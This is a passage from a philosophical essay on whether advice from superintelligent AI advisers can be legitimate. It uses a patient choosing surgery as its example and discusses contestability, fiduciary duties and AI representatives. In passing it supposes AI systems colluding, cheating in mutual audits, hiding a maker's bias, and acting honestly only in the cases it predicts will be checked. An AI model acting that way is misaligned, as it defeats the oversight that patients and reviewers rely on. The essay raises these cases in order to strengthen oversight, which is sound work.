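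The requirement about reasons comes from the philosopher John Rawls, and the one about contesting comes from Pettit. Rost argues that both assume "cognitive comparability", a rough likeness between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Nobody needed to state this assumption while everyone who governed was human.

The third premise depends on Rost's distinction between reasoning that is merely hidden and reasoning that no human could follow. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a diligent citizen could follow it. Rost expects that no one could follow a superintelligent system's reasoning, because a system that reasoned only in ways people can follow would lose its advantage over them.

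This last step doesn't always follow, because an adviser can be far better than people at finding an answer that they can easily check. Suppose it searches forty years of records and finds a single note that Ruth once reacted badly to an anaesthetic. Any doctor can read that note, even though none would have found it in time. Doctors can't so easily check an estimate that combines thousands of faint measurements, so Rost's premise applies to only some of what the adviser tells Ruth.

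People who can't follow the reasoning might still judge the results. Rost replies that they would need suitable measures, and that the system might be the only one able to tell whether a measure captures what people value. For example, a hospital that counts only deaths within thirty days will miss patients who survive but never regain their strength. This is a serious problem for a government weighing many people's interests, but less so for Ruth, who can say how much lasting weakness matters to her once someone mentions it, even if she hadn't thought of it.

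Rost also considers whether several systems could check one another. If a government relies on one system, a single fault can make everything fail, and Rost thinks better institutional design could fix this. Domination is harder to cure because the usual republican remedies, narrowing an official's powers or replacing the official, don't help when the problem is the gap itself. Several systems could restrain one another and still dominate people who have no influence over any of them, just as two feuding lords may stop each other from plundering a village while the villagers remain at their mercy.

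Rost is less definite about this elsewhere, and allows that systems with different aims might also reduce domination. That seems right if the villagers can use the rivalry, for instance by moving to the other lord's land or taking their complaints to him.

### Is the conclusion built into the argument?

Rost's requirements come from democratic and republican theory, which expects people to understand and contest power. A system defined as beyond human understanding seems certain to fail them, so the test can look circular. Rost gives two replies. First, the same requirements give mixed results for existing institutions, whereas a rigged test would have failed them all. Central banks largely satisfy accountability, for example, while the use of COMPAS in sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. Second, the theories' commitments should be stated openly, so that people can ask whether each failure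 reveals a fault in the system or a limit of the theory.

The mixed results show only that institutions can pass when the gap is bounded, which is consistent with the objection. Rost defines a radical gap partly by the failure of the checks, so the conclusion that they fail is almost true by definition. The other reply is better because it makes the conclusion conditional: if nobody can evaluate a system independently, its power cannot count as legitimate under these theories.

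That leaves open who has to do the evaluating. In Rost's example, staff economists help legislators oversee a central bank, and many of the legislators presumably couldn't do it alone.

### Lawyers, experts and rival AI systems

Suppose a laboratory matches a defendant's DNA to a crime scene. She knows no genetics, but her lawyer hires an expert who discovers that the laboratory mixed up two samples, and the court throws out the evidence. She has successfully contested the evidence without understanding the test, and the laboratory has had to answer for its mistake.

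This suggests that Rost's three failures need not occur together. It may be enough for accountability and effective contestation that someone on Ruth's side can evaluate the evidence. Rawls's requirement is stricter because citizens themselves must be able to assess the reasons. A representative could therefore protect Ruth well and still leave her without a medical explanation she understands. But Rawls was writing about the state, which forces its decisions on everyone. An adviser whose recommendations Ruth can refuse may not have to meet the same standard.

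David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, wants AI systems to hold one another to account. In *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, a collection of short pieces by Brin, Robin Hanson, Mike Godwin and others, he suggests rewarding them for pointing out rivals' faults, including those people would miss. He compares this to the way people already set lawyers against each other.

Brin (2023) argues in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* that the arrangement would need systems that are separate individuals, because parts of one system, or tools of one owner, can't be real rivals. A system that exposes another's fault should get something useful to it, such as memory or processing power. A system that grows large and behaves well could reproduce by dividing into smaller ones, which would keep the competition fair.

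Brin accepts that such a contest needs rules and referees, and expects some systems to cheat. He writes that "there comes a point when you must trust your children", and so hopes that more intelligent minds will see the benefits of fair competition and improve on it.

The main difficulty is that Brin's rival AI systems would need a referee. If a system earns processing power whenever it accuses a rival, it gains as much from a false accusation as from a true one, so somebody has to decide which accusations are true. Opposing lawyers argue before a judge who knows roughly as much law as they do, but Brin's systems would argue before people who know much less than the systems do, or before another AI system that people would have to trust. The systems might also collude.

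A rival also differs from a representative because it attacks whatever will win it a reward, whereas a representative, like a lawyer, takes instructions from a client. If Ruth cares more about the months of recovery than about the exact risk of a rupture, her representative should press the adviser on recovery. It should also tell her if her objection is weak.

Ruth would still have to decide how much to hand over to the representative. It could find objections and leave her to judge whether the adviser had answered them, as in a debate. If it also made that judgment, she would no longer need to follow the dispute, but she would depend on the representative almost as much as she had depended on the adviser.

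### Choosing the representative

If Ruth can't tell a good medical adviser from a bad one, she may be no better at choosing a critic of medical advisers. She could ask a third system to recommend a representative, but then she would have to choose that system, and she would face the same problem with each adviser she added.

This regress is a problem only if each question is as hard as the one before. Ruth may be unable to judge whether surgery is right for her, but a hospital may find it much easier to measure how often a representative notices an outdated scan. A track record on questions that people can check, the most promising of Goldman's kinds of evidence, could therefore give Ruth a reason to choose one representative over another.

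A representative's record on questions that have been checked helps with other questions only if it behaves the same way on both. Suppose a dishonest representative sides with the adviser's maker against its own client in one case in ten, and a hospital thoroughly investigates a random 5% of cases. Each case has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, so the chance of catching it over 500 cases is about 92%. But if it can predict which cases the hospital will investigate, and is honest in those, the chance is zero. It might easily predict this if the hospital can investigate only cases that a human can understand.

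Ruth can also dismiss her representative without knowing exactly what it did wrong. This power gives the representative a reason to serve her well only if she tends to dismiss bad ones. If she dismisses any that tell her unwelcome things, she will end up with a flatterer. A patients' association that saw the results of thousands of cases could use the power more wisely. It would need a replacement ready, because a formal power is not enough without the practical ability to use it, as Rost says of powers to override a governing system.

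Another possibility is to agree in advance on what happens when the adviser and the representative disagree. Suppose an adviser recommends surgery to 1,000 patients like Ruth, and 100 of them do not need it. (These figures are invented, apart from the one-in-ten chance of dying in surgery.) The representative objects in 60 of those 100 cases and in 45 of the other 900. Each objection postpones the operation for a month, and then a new scan shows whether the patient needs it.

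The 60 patients avoid an operation that would have killed about six of them. If each patient who needs surgery has a 1% chance of dying from a burst artery in a month, the delay kills on average fewer than one of the 45. The rule saves lives without anyone having to work out who is right while the two disagree.

The rule still depends on how well the representative chooses its objections. One that objected to every recommendation would save ten lives but lead to nine deaths. The right default also depends on the monthly risk. Above about 13%, even the more careful representative's objections would cause more deaths than they prevented. Someone has to estimate that risk beforehand and watch for a representative that objects too often because its owner profits when patients wait.

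Each of these solutions needs an institution, such as a hospital board or a regulator, to keep records, dismiss bad representatives and set the defaults. Ruth knows only moderately less than the people who run these institutions, so she can challenge them through complaints, courts and elections. The regress can therefore end with people whom others know how to hold to account. They may be lazy or serve the companies they are meant to supervise, but these are familiar faults with partial remedies. These remedies work only if the institution can measure something useful without relying on the systems it is judging.

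### A representative that starts from its client's values

A representative could be very competent and still care about the wrong things. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) proposes an AI adviser built around its user's values. (Benjamin Lang is a different philosopher from Benjamin Lange, who wrote about AI companions.) Lang describes a problem much like the regress. People have little reason to choose an adviser that follows a fixed doctrine, such as Calvinism or utilitarianism, unless they already partly accept that doctrine. A personalised adviser avoids this by first learning what the user values, through interviews, questionnaires or records of behaviour.

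The adviser builds one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to be, and its advice aims to bring the first closer to the second. This becomes difficult when the user rejects the second model. Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian whose host offers her meat. The adviser reminds her that she wants to stop eating meat, and she replies that she doesn't. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the beginning, her values may have changed, or she may be making an excuse. If the adviser always believed her, it would indulge her excuses, but if it always held her to her old values, it would not let her change. Lang calls this dilemma the Anchoring Problem.

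Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser asks what has changed, explains any doubts and expects reasons in return. It asks for more explanation when a change is large and sudden. It can decline to update its picture of the user, but it can't veto the user's decision. Suppose Ruth has always said she would rather risk surgery than live in fear, but the night before the operation she says she wants to wait. Her representative should ask whether she has learned something new or is simply frightened, and then pass on whatever she decides.

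The adviser could also create the values it claims to have found, which Lang calls the Interference Problem. A user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false description of herself and gradually come to fit it. Lang replies that friends and advertisers already influence people's values, and suggests that the adviser should by default use plain text and present facts in the least biasing way it can.

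Outsiders might also control the adviser. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma in which people either are overwhelmed by complex decisions or lose some autonomy by getting help from systems that someone else controls. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (Queloz, 2025) argues that Lang's proposal neglects this inequality of power. Queloz wants to put preventing domination first and to let the public contest the norms that such advisers follow.

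Lang accepts both demands, but also argues in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that the design itself should keep outsiders out. Once paired with a user, the adviser has "only a single intake valve", which admits only the user's statements and data. Lang concedes that it would be difficult to verify that a supposedly personalised adviser was not a Trojan horse for someone else's values.

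This concession matters because a company could build a bias into the adviser before Ruth used it. The valve would also stop her representative from doing part of its job, because challenging a medical recommendation requires new research and the other adviser's arguments, which come from outside. It may be better to use a personalised adviser only to state her priorities, and a separate representative to argue about the medicine.

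Queloz also points out that co-reasoning is unequal, because the adviser can say that the user felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Lang answers that strong evidence should be hard to resist, and would be just as hard to resist if it came from thirty close friends and relatives. But thirty friends can disagree, and the adviser alone decides which occasions to mention. Ruth would need to know how many occasions pointed the other way, and someone other than the adviser would have to be able to check that number.

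### Relying on the adviser's duties

A different approach is to make the adviser, or its maker, responsible for serving Ruth's interests. The law does this with fiduciaries, such as trustees and lawyers, who must act with loyalty and care towards the people who depend on them. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain that such duties exist because people can't all train as doctors and lawyers, so they must rely on experts who could take advantage of them. No contract can say in advance everything an expert should do, so the law sets broad standards and lets courts decide afterwards whether the expert met them.

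Erickson's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) would apply this standard to conversational AI, or to the companies behind it. Like a good parent or doctor, the system could make honest mistakes. But if it recommended business loans and its owner took money from payday lenders, it would have to disclose that. If a conflict of interest were harmful enough, the system might have to refuse to advise at all.

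Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the fiduciary duties on the developer, which designs an assistant to seem to act for its users and so invites them to rely on it. Loyalty means the developer must not sacrifice users' interests to its own interest in keeping them engaged. Care includes looking for harms that build up too slowly for users to notice. Good faith limits the purposes for which the developer may change the system, and candour requires it to tell users about important changes.

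A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. Lange compares such a developer to a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits, and who is in breach even if the venture succeeds. The republican objection to Torvald is similar in holding that his power over Nora is wrong however kindly he uses it. But Pettit would give Nora control over that power, while fiduciary law would require Torvald to use it for her benefit.

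Under Lange's account, a developer must remove a conflict of interest if it can, and otherwise prevent it from affecting decisions. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. This could have drastic consequences for AI advisers. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice she gives, but if a company has trained its assistant partly on how long people keep using it, the conflict has helped shape the advice itself.

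### Raz and the authority of a good adviser

Raz's account in *The Problem of Authority* also makes legitimacy depend mainly on how well the stronger party serves the weaker one. Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His main condition is that following the authority helps people act on reasons they already have. The adviser meets this condition for Ruth if it would serve her wish for a long life without constant fear better than her own judgment would.

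Advice is not an order, so Raz's account applies to Ruth only if she lets the adviser's judgment replace her own. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a similar view about belief, in which the output of a sufficiently reliable AI system replaces a user's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Part of the argument is arithmetical. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time about whether to operate or wait. A patient who overrules it in a fifth of cases, on hunches unrelated to whether it is wrong, is right only 74% of the time.

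The calculation changes if she has information that the adviser lacks. Someone who overrules the adviser only after finding that it used another patient's scan will usually make a better judgment than the adviser did. So the argument is a good reason to avoid contesting medical judgments on a hunch, but not to stop contesting them altogether.

Raz's second condition is that getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself. This is true of whether Ruth's artery will burst, but it may not be true of whether she should accept a one-in-ten chance of death to be free of years of anxiety. Even an excellent adviser might have no authority over her on that second question.

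People must also be able to know that an authority meets the conditions, and Placani (2021) doubts that they can. Ruth therefore faces the problem of choosing a representative again, because she needs someone else to have measured the adviser's record. That measurement amounts to a second opinion about the adviser, though not about her artery.

### Can duties replace the three conditions?

A duty protects Ruth only if the company keeps it, and she may be unable to tell whether it does. Rost finds fiduciary theory the most favorable to superintelligent government, because it does not require people to have chosen the system or to match its knowledge. But the theory requires that people can assess the system's performance and end the relationship. A radical gap between people and the system threatens both abilities, so Rost concludes that the gap weakens this theory the most.

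Lange doesn't rely on users to enforce the duties, because users can't see how a developer trains or monitors its system, and leaving doesn't protect them from choices the developer makes for its own reasons. Lange wants independent reviewers, with no commercial ties to the developer, to have access to its training data and monitoring systems and authority to publish what they find. These reviewers would contest the developer's choices on behalf of all users at once. So even an account that begins with duties needs some form of contestability and a second opinion, though an institution can provide both for Ruth.

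Lange also addresses Khan and Pozen's objections to earlier proposals for treating digital platforms as fiduciaries. They argued that the platforms' conflicts of interest may be too deep, that enforcement may be impossible at such a scale, and that the reassuring label "fiduciary" may discourage stronger measures. In response, Lange limits the account to assistants that people use over long periods and presents it as a supplement to regulation and competition policy. This makes the proposal more modest, but the worry about enforcement remains unless a reviewer's findings have consequences.

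The three conditions must be accompanied by duties. Without a duty of loyalty, a representative could agree to be paid for its silence by the company it was supposed to challenge.

A father tells his four-year-old that an injection will stop her from getting ill, and she holds out her arm. He does not wrong her, although she can't really challenge him, leave him or find another opinion. This doesn't show that his duties to her are enough, because she has two other protections. Her mother, a doctor or a court can challenge him for her, even though she didn't choose any of them, and she will grow up and be able to judge what he did. An adult who takes advice from an ever more capable AI system may never catch up with it, so they would have to rely entirely on others to challenge it for them.

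A trusting patient is a harder case. A man has had the same family doctor for thirty years, takes whatever she prescribes and has never asked anyone else. Her influence seems legitimate even though he has never used the options open to him. He could still change doctors, complain to the medical board or ask a pharmacist.

Suppose that he and the doctor move to a remote island with no other doctor, no medical board and no boat until spring. She remains as honest and careful as before. It is hard to believe that her advice now wrongs him merely because he has lost these options. A person who fulfils her duties as an adviser can apparently give legitimate advice even when the recipient cannot contest it, leave or get a second opinion.

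But the man is in a worse position than he was at home. If the doctor became careless, he might not find out, and nobody could stop her. If he has a complaint, it is against anyone who could have arranged a check on her and did not, and on the island there may be no such person. The maker of an AI adviser, by contrast, could usually open its records to an independent reviewer. Lange notes that a doctor cannot unilaterally set and revise the terms of her relationship with a patient, whereas a developer designs the relationship and can keep changing it. A company with that much control has less excuse than the doctor for asking people to rely on its good character.
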